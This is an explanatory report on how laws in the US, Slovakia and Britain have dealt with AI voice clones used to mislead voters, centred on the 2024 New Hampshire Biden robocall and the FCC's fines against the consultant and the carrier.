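# Legal responses to AI voice cloning in elections, 2019 to 2026

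## How a cloned voice reaches voters, and which laws can apply

A voice clone is synthetic speech that software makes to sound like a particular real person. It is a kind of deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that shows someone saying or doing something they did not. Studios, phone assistants and some politicians use voice cloning lawfully. Since 2023, others have used it to mislead voters in several countries, often shortly before polling day. In the best-known case, a robocall (an automatic telephone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice) imitated President Joe Biden in January 2024 and urged Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

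Much of the law that governments have used against voice cloning in elections is older than the technology. Telephone regulators have applied rules on unwanted calls, and prosecutors have used election offences written when campaigns relied on leaflets. Legislatures on several continents have also passed laws aimed specifically at deepfakes. All of these laws face a difficulty that ordinary fraud law does not, because the harm occurs on election day and a later judgment cannot restore anyone's vote.

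### How software makes a clone

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a typical cloning system, which needs a recording of the target's voice and a typed script. A speaker encoder reduces the recording to a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about the voice. A speech model uses those numbers and the script to predict how the words would sound in that voice, and a vocoder turns the prediction into audio. Early systems needed many recordings of each target and a new database for every voice. Current systems are trained on a very large body of speech by other people, so they need only a few seconds of the target's speech. A related technique, voice conversion, starts with a person speaking and replaces their voice while keeping the words.

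Qwen (2026), the AI model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released a system that clones a voice from three seconds of audio and speaks ten languages. Its licence lets anyone copy, alter and run it for free. A single recorded speech by a politician contains far more audio than the system needs.

Paid services cost little more than free models. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports that the man who made the fake Biden audio earned $150 for it. He used ElevenLabs, whose instant cloning then started at $5 a month. By October 2026 the cheapest plan with that feature cost $6, according to Dupple's *ElevenLabs pricing in October 2026* (2026). Legally, a paid service differs from a free model because investigators can ask the company for customer accounts, and the company can refuse a request to clone a president's voice.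 Neither check exists for a model on a private computer, so duties on cloning companies will mostly catch careless forgers.

### What listeners and detectors can tell

Barrington and her colleagues also ran the most quoted listening study on voice clones. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 volunteers, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. They seldom confused two different people, even when the researchers had chosen similar voices, so they were not just answering "same" to everything. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-made. They recognised 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook a third of the real voices for AI.

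Newer work has replaced both of these 2024 figures. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same person 59% of the time. This is probably not a real drop from the earlier 80%, because the two studies used different kinds of recordings. The volunteers in the earlier study recorded everything through a single web application, while the *VIPBench* clips came from different interviews and podcasts. People sound different from one day to the next, so the same listeners accepted two genuine recordings of one person only 69% of the time. The ten-point gap between clones and genuine recordings is therefore the more useful number. Listeners also failed to pick the first speaker's name from a short list in 78% of trials, so the result applies better to a little-known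 candidate than to a president.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants tried to tell AI from human speech in 16 excerpts from scam calls. Their average accuracy was below chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current software reproduces. The experiment used few clips, none of them campaign messages, but it offers little support for advising voters to listen more carefully.

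Detection software does not reliably fill the gap. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on speeches from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and on fakes made from them. Their main measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to misclassify genuine and fake speech at the same rate. All three detectors score about 1% on a standard laboratory test, but they scored between 34% and 54% on the Brazilian material, where 50% is no better than chance. The best of them missed more than half of the clones made with Qwen's free model and labelled 42% of the genuine recordings fake. When the researchers compressed genuine clips into the common OGG format and converted them back, it labelled 95% of them fake. In clips where only a word or short phrase had been changed, such as "approved" to "rejected", the best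 detector caught 9% of the fakes, or 16% when the researchers made it scan each clip from end to end.

Labeling genuine recordings as fake is a serious error in a campaign. A politician caught on tape can call the recording a deepfake, and a detector may well wrongly classify it as one.

Audio is harder than video for people to check, but the evidence on detection software is mixed. A listener has no lips, lighting or background to compare with other footage. Barrington and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with political speeches in which people who had only the sound did worse than people who also saw the video. Telephone calls add another problem, since nobody can examine the words before the caller speaks them. *Robocalls* (2026) points out that any analysis has to run during the call, and *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that phone lines and background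 noise weaken detectors. Sun and colleagues judge that audio detection lags behind the detection of fake images and video, but that lead may mean little outside the laboratory. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated on social media, and simple manipulations defeated the tools most easily in video.

### Authorised and deceptive clones

The same software produces clones that the speaker wants. Indian parties have used them to address voters in languages a leader does not speak, and a candidate who has lost her voice to illness can use one to keep campaigning. A clone can mislead listeners even if the speaker approved it. In October 2023, New York residents received robocalls in which a clone of Mayor Eric Adams's voice spoke Mandarin and Yiddish. Adams had approved the calls, but he speaks neither language, and a listener could easily have believed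 that he did.

The laws differ in whose consent or knowledge matters. Laws that protect a person's voice require the speaker's consent. Disclaimer laws allow deepfakes in campaign material if a label informs the audience. US telephone law requires the consent of the person who answers the call, so a campaign can break it by using a clone of its own candidate's voice, even with the candidate's permission.

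### Routes to the voter and the laws that fit them

A cloned voice that misleads voters usually reaches them by one of four routes. The route largely determines who could stop it and which body of law best applies.

| Route | Who could stop it | Law with the best grip | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | The phone companies that carry it | Telephone law, election offences | The call is over in under a minute and often leaves no copy |
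| Messaging app | The people who forward it | Election offences, deepfake laws | Encryption hides the content, and forwarding hides the source |
| Social media post | The platform | Deepfake laws, platform duties | Copies reappear on other accounts |
| Broadcast advertisement | The station, the buyer | Disclaimer laws, defamation | US stations may not censor a candidate's own advertisements |

Telephone law has the narrowest scope and does not cover a clip on Facebook, but it makes a case against a robocall the easiest to prove. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans spoofing, or making a call display a false number, with intent to defraud or cause harm. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting, enforces both. Neither statute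 requires anyone to decide whether the message was true. Investigators can also find a call's origin by traceback, which means following it back through each phone company that carried it.

Older election offences apply to any medium, so they cover audio without amendment. They include deceiving or intimidating people out of voting, impersonating a candidate or official, and publishing false statements about a candidate. A clone that gives the wrong polling date fits the first of these, but one in which a candidate seems to admit taking bribes may fit none of them, particularly in the United States, where the Constitution protects a good deal of false political speech. Prosecutors must also identify a suspect and, usually, prove intent.

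Legislators have tried to close that gap with laws written for deepfakes. Some are disclaimer laws, and others are election-window bans, which forbid deceptive deepfakes only for a set number of days before a vote. A few countries ban them for the whole campaign. Whether such a law covers a cloned voice depends on its definitions, and some early ones mention only video. In the US Congress, the REAL Political Advertisements Act would require political advertisements to disclose AI-generated audio. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a bill that has not become law.

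Platform duties, which fall on the company that hosts a clip, are growing fastest. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) coded 409 laws, drafts and policies on false or harmful online information worldwide. Platforms were among the targets of 38% of those adopted before 2016 and 69% of those adopted between 2023 and 2025. The United States is the major exception because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

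Personal rights belong to the person whose voice was copied. Defamation law covers a clone that damages a reputation, if the victim can find someone to sue. Newer proposals would protect the voice itself. Denmark proposed in 2025 to give people control over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice, and the NO FAKES Act, another bill in the US Congress, would ban unauthorised digital replicas. Sharma and colleagues note that celebrities have more resources to get such replicas removed. A town council candidate is unlikely to have the same resources. Voters misled by the clone generally have no claim under these rights.

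### Remedies before and after the vote

Three remedies can work while people are still deciding how to vote. A takedown order is an official demand that a platform or party remove content, usually within a deadline. A correction puts an accurate statement beside the false one or in its place. An injunction is a court order to stop doing something, and a judge can grant one provisionally before a full trial. Fines, prison and loss of office nearly always come later, because they require a finding of guilt or liability. In a British case that predates AI voice cloning, an election court unseated the MP Phil Woolas in November 2010, six months after the vote, for false statements about his opponent.

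Legislators have tended to prefer punishment, the slower kind of remedy. Of the 409 instruments that Abbas and colleagues coded, 70% provide for fines and 59% for imprisonment, while 41% provide for removal and 26% for correction. These shares cover all subjects, from public health to child safety, and exclude state and provincial laws, which include most US election deepfake laws.

One reason to hesitate over the quick remedies is that somebody has to decide, within hours or days, that the content is false. A preliminary review by Abbas and colleagues found that where a law creates that power, a minister or agency commonly decides first and a court reviews the decision later. Courts have resisted some of these schemes. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that let an official unit label information about the Indian government as false, and in November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional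 Court annulled a criminal ban on false information. Whether a recording is synthetic is a narrower question than whether a political claim is true, and officials can in principle answer it without taking sides. But the Brazilian detector results suggest that they will often have to rely on methods other than detectors, such as finding the original speech or the person who made the fake.

### Deterrence

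A penalty imposed after the vote can still protect an election if the threat of it deters someone from making the fake. In the classical account of deterrence, which goes back to the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria in 1764, this depends on how likely, how quick and how severe the punishment is. The expected cost of a fine is its size multiplied by the chance of being caught. A $1 million fine with a 1% chance of being caught has an expected cost of $10,000, while a $50,000 fine with a 50% chance has an expected cost of $25,000, so the smaller fine should deter more. Delay weakens deterrence because people give less weight to a loss that is years away. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity.

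Penalties are a weak deterrent against anonymous clips on messaging apps. The forger spends a few dollars at most, gets the benefit on polling day, and may live abroad or never be identified. If the chance of punishment is close to zero, a longer prison sentence adds almost no deterrence. Known campaign staff, phone companies and platforms can still be found after the election, and they have licences or reputations to lose. The threat of a penalty is therefore likely to work better on those who carry or commission a fake than on those who make it.

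That expectation is hard to test, because there is no record of fakes that were never made. The enforcement lag, the time from a fake's first circulation to legal action against it, is much easier to measure when the date of first circulation is known.

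## 2019 to 2023: the first deepfake election laws and the first voice fakes before a vote

In 2019 Texas and California became two of the first US states to restrict deepfakes of candidates close to an election. Legislators in both states were acting on warnings, because nobody had yet aimed a convincing malicious deepfake at an American candidate. They had different expectations of what form one would take, and those in Texas expected a video.

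### Texas: thirty days, video only

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 141 to 3, and took effect on 1 September 2019. The law makes it an offence to create a "deep fake video" and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". The offence is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail.

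The wording of the Texas offence matters more than its penalty. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, a House committee struck out the words limiting the offence to videos made with artificial intelligence, so ordinary editing counts too. The law also joins creating and publishing with "and", so a prosecutor has to show that the same person did both. Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019) reported that a Texan who passed on a video made elsewhere would be liable, but the enacted text does not support that. In *Deepfakes Remain A Threat Ahead Of 2024 Elections* (2023), the lawyer Douglas Mirell concludes that people who only create a fake, or only distribute one, face no criminal liability.

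The Texas law covers only video, so it doesn't apply to a robocall or a sound clip. It doesn't cover still images either. In April 2024, a political group mailed voters a doctored image of the state House speaker, Dade Phelan, hugging the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the political attorney Andrew Cates told a House committee, "It's not against the law here." The law might cover a cloned voice in a fake video if a court agreed that speaking is an "action".

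Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer who specialises in deepfakes, told Route Fifty in 2019 that it was "a fair question how many people are going to be prosecuted". The best-documented attempt to use the law was a complaint rather than a charge. On 19 September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, complained to the Travis County sheriff about two AI-generated videos of her that her opponent, Dan Patrick, had posted on X. She swore that she "did not personally do or say the things depicted". *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reports that Patrick's account removed the videos the next day.

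Patrick's spokesman called the videos an obvious parody and said the campaign had published none of them within 30 days of the election. Goodwin filed her complaint 45 days before election day but exactly 30 days before early voting began, and she argued that the window should be counted from early voting. The statute does not specify which date counts, so the window could open two weeks after a fake has already influenced people who vote early.

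### California: sixty days, audio included

California's law, signed on 3 October 2019 and in force from January 2020, is wider in almost every respect, but prosecutors do not enforce it. *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) covers any image, audio or video recording of a candidate that someone has intentionally manipulated, if a reasonable person would think it authentic and get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the original. The law bans distributing such material within 60 days of an election with intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. The ban applies to distributors whether or not they made the fake.

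The law also sets out a disclaimer. For audio, a voice must say clearly at the beginning and end that the audio "has been manipulated", and must repeat this at least every two minutes in a longer recording.

The candidate whose voice or likeness appears can ask a court for an injunction or damages, and courts must hear such cases ahead of others. Winning is hard because the candidate needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and must prove actual malice, meaning that the distributor knew the material was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The law leaves Section 230 untouched, so candidates cannot use it to sue platforms. Voters cannot sue either, because the 2019 law suspended an older California rule that let any registered voter seek an injunction against doctored campaign photographs.

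Some of these limits followed objections from civil liberties groups and the media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the state's American Civil Liberties Union, broadcasters and news publishers in opposing the bill in EFF's *Senate Floor Alert* (2019). They argued that it would make distributors police political speech without first-hand knowledge of what was fake. The final text exempts satire, news outlets that say the material's authenticity is in doubt, and stations paid to air a deceptive advertisement. Anyone suing over a cloned voice in a paid broadcast advertisement would therefore have to sue the buyer.

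Nobody seems to have sued under the law. When legislators considered extending it in June 2022, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 972 (Berman)* (2022) reported no known cases under it and no known challenges to it. Mirell still found no reported case in September 2023. He blamed the 60-day limit, the immunity of platforms, the burden of proving intent, and the lack of any guarantee that people who saw a fake would learn it was fake.

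The committee's staff found one sign that the law had changed behaviour. In September 2020 Impressions, an app for making deepfakes, removed Donald Trump from its list of celebrities and cited the law among its reasons. This fits the theory of deterrence, because an identifiable company reacted to a law aimed mainly at other people. But it was a single case, and the staff called the evidence on deterrence "scant". They recommended no great change, reasoning that a law with so few visible effects was unlikely to do much harm if it continued. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022) became law that September and moved the expiry date from January 2023 to January 2027.

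### The election that gave the laws little to do

Both laws were in force for the November 2020 presidential election. Senators, researchers and security firms had warned for two years that a deepfake might swing it. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, lists many of these warnings and gives four reasons why no malicious political deepfake of any consequence appeared: platforms intervened more, states passed new laws, the technology was still difficult to use, and the public had become more alert to disinformation.

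The laws look like the weakest of the four explanations. Only two states had them, neither as closely contested in the presidential race as Pennsylvania or Georgia, yet malicious deepfakes were absent nationwide. The difficulty of making them explains more. A convincing fake needed a lot of training data and computing time, and it might leave traces that led back to its maker. Ordinary editing could mislead people with less effort. The video that California's legislators had in mind when they passed their law was a real speech by Pelosi, slowed down until she sounded drunk. It took no AI to make, and the false impression came largely from her voice.

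Platform rules probably helped too. In January 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove synthetic or edited content likely to make people think "a subject of the video" had said words they never said. The rule did not cover audio without pictures, a gap that would matter later. There was already some reason to worry about fake audio. Meneses cites an online quiz about a synthetic Richard Nixon in which 49% of visitors thought the altered face was real and 65% thought the voice was real. People who choose to take an online quiz are not a representative sample of voters, but the difference is large.

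Congress did not fill the gaps in the state laws. Mirell recounts that a 2020 bill with a 60-day ban and prison terms of up to five years never got a committee hearing. A broader ban on deceptive audio and visual material in campaigns passed the House 220 to 208 as part of a larger bill but stalled in the Senate. In August 2023 the Federal Election Commission agreed only to ask the public whether its existing rules on fraudulent campaign advertising already applied to AI.

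### Slovakia, September 2023

Slovakia held a snap general election on 30 September 2023. The main contenders were Robert Fico, a former prime minister who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia. Two days before the vote, a recording began to spread in which Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The two voices talked about buying votes from the Roma minority. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, they also discussed manipulating the count and bribing journalists. The conversation never took place, though Tódová said afterwards, "It sounded like my voice."

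VSquare's *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* traces the clip to Telegram, where it came from a hidden account at 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister known for his pro-Kremlin views, posted it to a channel with more than 10,000 followers. The International Press Institute's case study *Fake voices of Europe* also gives 12:05 as the time of his post, but in the morning. Both give the date as 28 September, two days before the vote. A second fake, in which Šimečka seemed to propose raising the price of beer, circulated around the same time.

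Šimečka and Denník N denounced the recording at once, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI, and Šimečka posted a video of himself on Facebook. Police acted on the day of the leak. *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign* (Sybera, 2023) reports an official warning to the public on 28 September against deepfakes and manipulated recordings, which had no binding force. The first step towards a legal case was a prosecutor's decision to investigate, which the Coalition For Women In Journalism welcomed in *Slovakia* when the clip had already spread widely. The enforcement lag was short, but the vote was only two days away, and no penalty could have been imposed in that time.

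Slovakia had no deepfake law, but its criminal code covered defamation, so Šimečka and Tódová could file an ordinary complaint against whoever was responsible. To pursue it, investigators had to find out who was behind a hidden account on a messaging service, and a defamation case takes months even with a known defendant. Harabin was easy to identify, but a case against someone who shares a recording usually depends on whether he knew it was fake. A law like California's would have raised the same problem of proof. A law like Texas's might not have covered the clip, which circulated as a video file but was deceptive only in its sound.

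One Slovak law did apply, but it worked against the victims. Politicians and media outlets are supposed to stay silent about the campaign for 48 hours before the polls open. A report quoted in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (Schneier, 2023) concluded that this rule made the recording difficult to debunk widely. The silence is meant to protect voters from last-minute accusations, but it restrains newspapers and parties far more than anonymous accounts. VSquare notes that Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the same two days to accuse the United States of interfering in the election. Denials of the recording still appeared, but the silence weakened debunking, the only remedy available in time.

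The platform rule failed because Meta, which owns Facebook, still applied its manipulated-media policy only to video that showed people saying words they had not said. The company therefore had no clear ground under that policy for removing a fake whose substance was audio. More than four months passed before Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its decisions, called for an overhaul. Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble* quotes the board's co-chair, Michael McConnell, who singled out the missing rule on audio as perhaps the most worrying gap. The EU's Digital Services Act had imposed new duties on the largest platforms a month before the vote, but Telegram was not among those platforms.

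### Did the recording change the result?

Fico's party won, and the story that a deepfake had decided the election spread around the world. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, thought there was "a plausible case" that the fake had affected the outcome, because the stakes were high and it came at a critical moment. Those reasons suggest that an effect was possible, but they do not measure one.

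The recording is unlikely to have decided the election, because Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead of Šimečka's. To produce that gap by itself, it would have had to move roughly one voter in forty directly from Šimečka to Fico within two days, or keep about twice as many of Šimečka's supporters at home. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a research article on the "Slovak case" in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, puts more weight on low-trust environments and on politicians who amplify misinformation. The campaign supports this view. Several parties, including Fico's, had already been telling voters that the election might be manipulated, so the fake appeared to confirm a claim that many people had heard from real politicians. It may have hardened opinions more than it changed them, but no survey taken between the Thursday and the Saturday can separate the two effects.

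### Britain, October and November 2023

Two fakes of British politicians followed within weeks, both well before a vote. On 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party's annual conference opened, a clip appeared on X in which party leader Keir Starmer seemed to swear at his staff. In November another clip imitated the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, belittling the Armistice Day commemorations when a pro-Palestinian march was planned for the same weekend.

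British election law had an offence that fitted the content of the fakes better than anything in Slovak law. The rule, under which Phil Woolas lost his seat in 2010, forbids false statements, including audio, about a candidate's personal character or conduct. But the statement must be meant to affect the candidate's result at an election. London's mayoral election was not until May 2024, and the general election came in July, nearly nine months after the Starmer clip, so a prosecutor would have struggled to connect either fake to an election. Both men could in principle have sued for defamation. Parliament had just approved a new offence of sending knowingly false messages to cause harm, but it took effect only at the end of January 2024.

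## January to September 2024: the New Hampshire robocall and US telephone law

The clips of Starmer and Khan circulated months before any vote, on platforms where an uploader can stay anonymous. On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters in the state received robocalls that used a cloned voice. The calls travelled over the telephone network, where each company that handles a call can look up which company passed it on. Sixteen days after the calls, investigators publicly named the company that had sent them. A little over eight months after the calls, the FCC fined the man who ordered them $6 million.

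### A weekend's work

Steve Kramer was a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states. The fullest account of what he did is the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the decision to fine him, which draws on his emails and an interview he gave to investigators. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that sells automated calls, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician familiar with AI software. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

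In the call, a voice like Biden's complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into the Republican primary. It called this "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's that Kramer had chosen because it "gets people's attention". It then asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that anyone who voted in Tuesday's primary could not vote again in November.

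Kramer chose the caller ID just as carefully. Biden's name was not on the New Hampshire ballot, so his supporters were urging people to write it in. Kramer searched the federal filings of the committee behind that effort and found the mobile number of its treasurer, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He told Voice Broadcasting to display that number because he expected New Hampshire residents to be more likely to answer a local call. With his agreement, the company added a line at the end of the message telling listeners to call the same number to opt out of further calls.

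Kramer supplied a list of people who had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary and asked for the robocalls to start at 6:15 p.m. The last of the 9,581 robocalls went out at 7:12. A puzzled recipient rang the treasurer at about 6:17, and the treasurer received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers by 8:00.

The treasurer complained to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning. That day the office issued a public warning, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), that the voice appeared to be artificial. The office advised voters to disregard the message and said that voting in the primary would not cost them their vote in November. News outlets were already covering the calls, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, with about three times as many votes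 as his nearest rival, Dean Phillips. His lead was several times larger than the number of calls, so the robocall cannot have changed the winner, though it may have kept some people at home.

Kramer had done paid work for the Phillips campaign, which he said knew nothing of the calls. He told the Associated Press that he had wanted to show the dangers of AI and push lawmakers to act (WBUR, *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters*, 2024). His conduct at the time fits that explanation badly. On the Monday he texted the magician a link to a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician later said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted his role only on 26 February, three days after the magician named him to NBC News. If he had admitted it before polling day, the demonstration would have worked just as well and harmed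 fewer people.

### Tracing the calls

Kramer had wrongly assured the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed the number. Spoofing changes the caller ID that the recipient sees, but it does not hide which phone company handed the call to which. Investigators start with the time of one call and the number it reached, then follow those handovers back until a company names a customer instead of another carrier. In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies designated by the FCC, runs these searches. Two call-screening services, YouMail and Nomorobo, initially helped identify the New Hampshire calls, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024).

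The search led to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of the calls onto the public network, and Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. The Industry Traceback Group reported both names to the FCC by 31 January, ten days after the calls. Traceback could go no further because Life was a customer and not a carrier, so the FCC needed a subpoena to learn the rest. Life replied on 7 February that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had sent the calls through Life's equipment, and that its client was Kramer. Investigators therefore had Kramer's name 16 days before the public did.

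Everyone in this chain was in the United States, had a business name and kept records. A caller abroad would have been harder to reach, because investigators would have traced the call to the American company that accepted it from overseas and then needed another country's help. Kramer was easier to pursue than the owner of the hidden account in Slovakia, who used no intermediary with billing records.

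### One law for the voice, another for the number

The TCPA requires consent for calls that use an artificial or recorded voice, whether to home lines or mobile phones (Orrick, *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations*, 2024). One exception in FCC rules lets non-commercial callers, including campaigns, leave up to three recorded messages in 30 days on a home landline without consent. This exception does not apply to mobile phones. Any recorded message must also give the caller's true identity, which the fake Biden message did not.

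The Truth in Caller ID Act governs the number shown on caller ID. Whether a call violates the Act depends on the caller's intent, regardless of the recipient's consent or type of phone.

On 8 February the FCC released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a declaratory ruling, which is a formal statement of how an agency reads existing law. The commissioners, who had adopted it on 2 February, less than two weeks after the calls, confirmed that an "artificial" voice under the TCPA includes one generated by AI. The FCC (2024) overstated the decision in the headline of its announcement, which said that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. Wiley, the law firm that represented Lingo, pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as any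 other artificial or recorded call. Wiley had a client to defend, but Goodwin also described the ruling as a clarification that did not widen the law in *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024).

The TCPA would have covered the New Hampshire calls without the ruling, because it applies to "artificial or prerecorded" voices and Voice Broadcasting played an audio file that Kramer had sent it the day before. The file would have counted as prerecorded even if Biden had read the script himself. The FCC had already used the TCPA in a similar case that involved no AI. In 2023 it fined John Burkman and Jacob Wohl about $5 million over recorded calls to mobile phones in 2020 that discouraged people from voting by post.

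The ruling matters more for software that composes its speech during the call and can hold a conversation. Nothing in such a call is prerecorded, so the TCPA applies only if the voice is "artificial", and a caller could have argued that a fluent, responsive voice was not. The FCC closed off that argument. It also announced the ruling as a new tool for state attorneys general, but they could already sue over any prerecorded call, so the ruling gave them certainty about calls with speech generated live.

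Kramer claimed on a radio programme that the regulations would never have changed without him. At most he sped up the change, because the FCC had already suggested the same reading of the TCPA in an inquiry it opened in November 2023, as a legal commentary on JD Supra noted.

### How the FCC arrived at $6 million

The FCC did not rely on the TCPA when it proposed fines on 23 May. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the agency accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the law's restrictions. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) says both proposed fines concerned the false caller ID and not the AI voice. The FCC did not explain the choice, but a TCPA case would have required it to determine which calls went to mobile phones, which went to landlines, and who had consented. A spoofing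 case needed only the number and proof of Kramer's intent.

The intent was easy to show because Kramer had described it himself. The FCC found that he meant to defraud voters with three false claims: that Biden had recorded the message, that voting in the primary would use up their vote in November, and that calling the number would take them off a list. Unlike ordinary fraud law, the Truth in Caller ID Act does not require a victim who acted on the lie, so the FCC never had to find a voter who had stayed home because of the call. That is a great advantage in an election case, because public records show who voted but not why others didn't.

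The FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm the treasurer, who spent the evening of the calls and all of the next day dealing with the consequences. This finding did not depend on the recording, so Kramer would have been liable even if he had used his own voice.

The FCC calculated the fine in three steps:

1. Its staff checked a sample of 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each displayed the treasurer's number.
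2. It applied $1,000 per call, its usual starting figure for mass spoofing, which gave $3 million.
3. It doubled the rate to $2,000 per call because the conduct was intentional, egregious and substantially harmful, which gave $6 million.

The cloned voice helped increase the fine, although it was not itself the violation. The FCC listed the imitation of the president among its reasons for calling the conduct egregious, and it cited the misuse of AI as a further ground for a larger penalty.

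At $2,000 for every call, the fine would have been about $19.2 million, and the law allowed up to $14,067 per violation. The FCC used a sample because checking every call takes time. It also reasoned, as it had in earlier cases, that a higher rate per call was unlikely to achieve more. This is consistent with deterrence theory, as the fine was already 40,000 times what the recording had cost.

In May the FCC had only issued a notice of apparent liability, which sets out allegations and caps any eventual fine at the proposed amount. Kramer acknowledged the notice by email but gave no substantive answer. On 26 September the FCC adopted an order fining him the full $6 million. Commissioner Nathan Simington, who had approved the proposal in May, dissented. Kramer had 30 days to pay from the order's release on 30 September, so payment was due six days before the presidential election. He did not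 pay, and the government could force him to only through a lawsuit by the Justice Department.

This was the FCC's third penalty for political robocalls since 2020, according to Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024). Besides the Burkman and Wohl case, the agency had fined Kenneth Moser about $10 million in 2020 for spoofed calls. Neither earlier penalty deterred Kramer, who used automated calls in his work. He may not have known about them, or may have expected the spoofed number to hide him.

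### Lingo and the duty to vouch for a number

The FCC also pursued the phone company. Since 30 June 2021, American carriers have had to run a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks. The carrier where a call starts attaches an encrypted signature that grades how much that carrier knows about the caller. The receiving carrier can use this grade to decide whether to block the call or mark it as suspicious.

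| Grade | What the first carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number displayed |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with whoever started the call |

Lingo gave an A grade to 3,978 of the calls it carried on 21 January, although Life had no connection with the treasurer's number. Lingo relied on a one-page form from July 2021 on which Life, a customer for 16 years, had ticked a box promising to identify its own customers and verify their numbers. In its first case over a wrong grade, the FCC concluded in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) that such a general promise verified nothing, because it left all the checking to the customer. The commissioners proposed a fine of $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls, or $2 million, and did not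 double it.

Lingo changed its account as the investigation went on. In February it told the FCC that its equipment had "inadvertently" given the calls an A grade. In March it defended the grade as company policy. In mid-May, shortly before the notice came out, it disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life that displayed the treasurer's number, more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported for the entire campaign. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and did not use it to calculate the fine. The September order against Kramer still used 9,581, so the usual figure for the campaign may be too low.

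Lingo could point to the industry standard behind the system, which mentions a business agreement as one way to establish that a customer may use a number. It also accused the FCC of applying new rules retroactively. Commissioner Brendan Carr, who concurred in the notice, warned the agency against "rulemaking through enforcement". *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (2024) describes the matter as fundamentally about call authentication and only touching on deepfakes. The FCC still had the better case, because an A rating is supposed to assure other carriers that somebody has checked the customer's right to use the number, and nobody had.

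Lingo also had reason to be suspicious of its traffic. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a group of state attorneys general, had warned the company about suspected illegal calls on 3 November 2023, 79 days before the fake Biden calls. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2024) reports that Lingo and Life had both been investigated over robocalls before.

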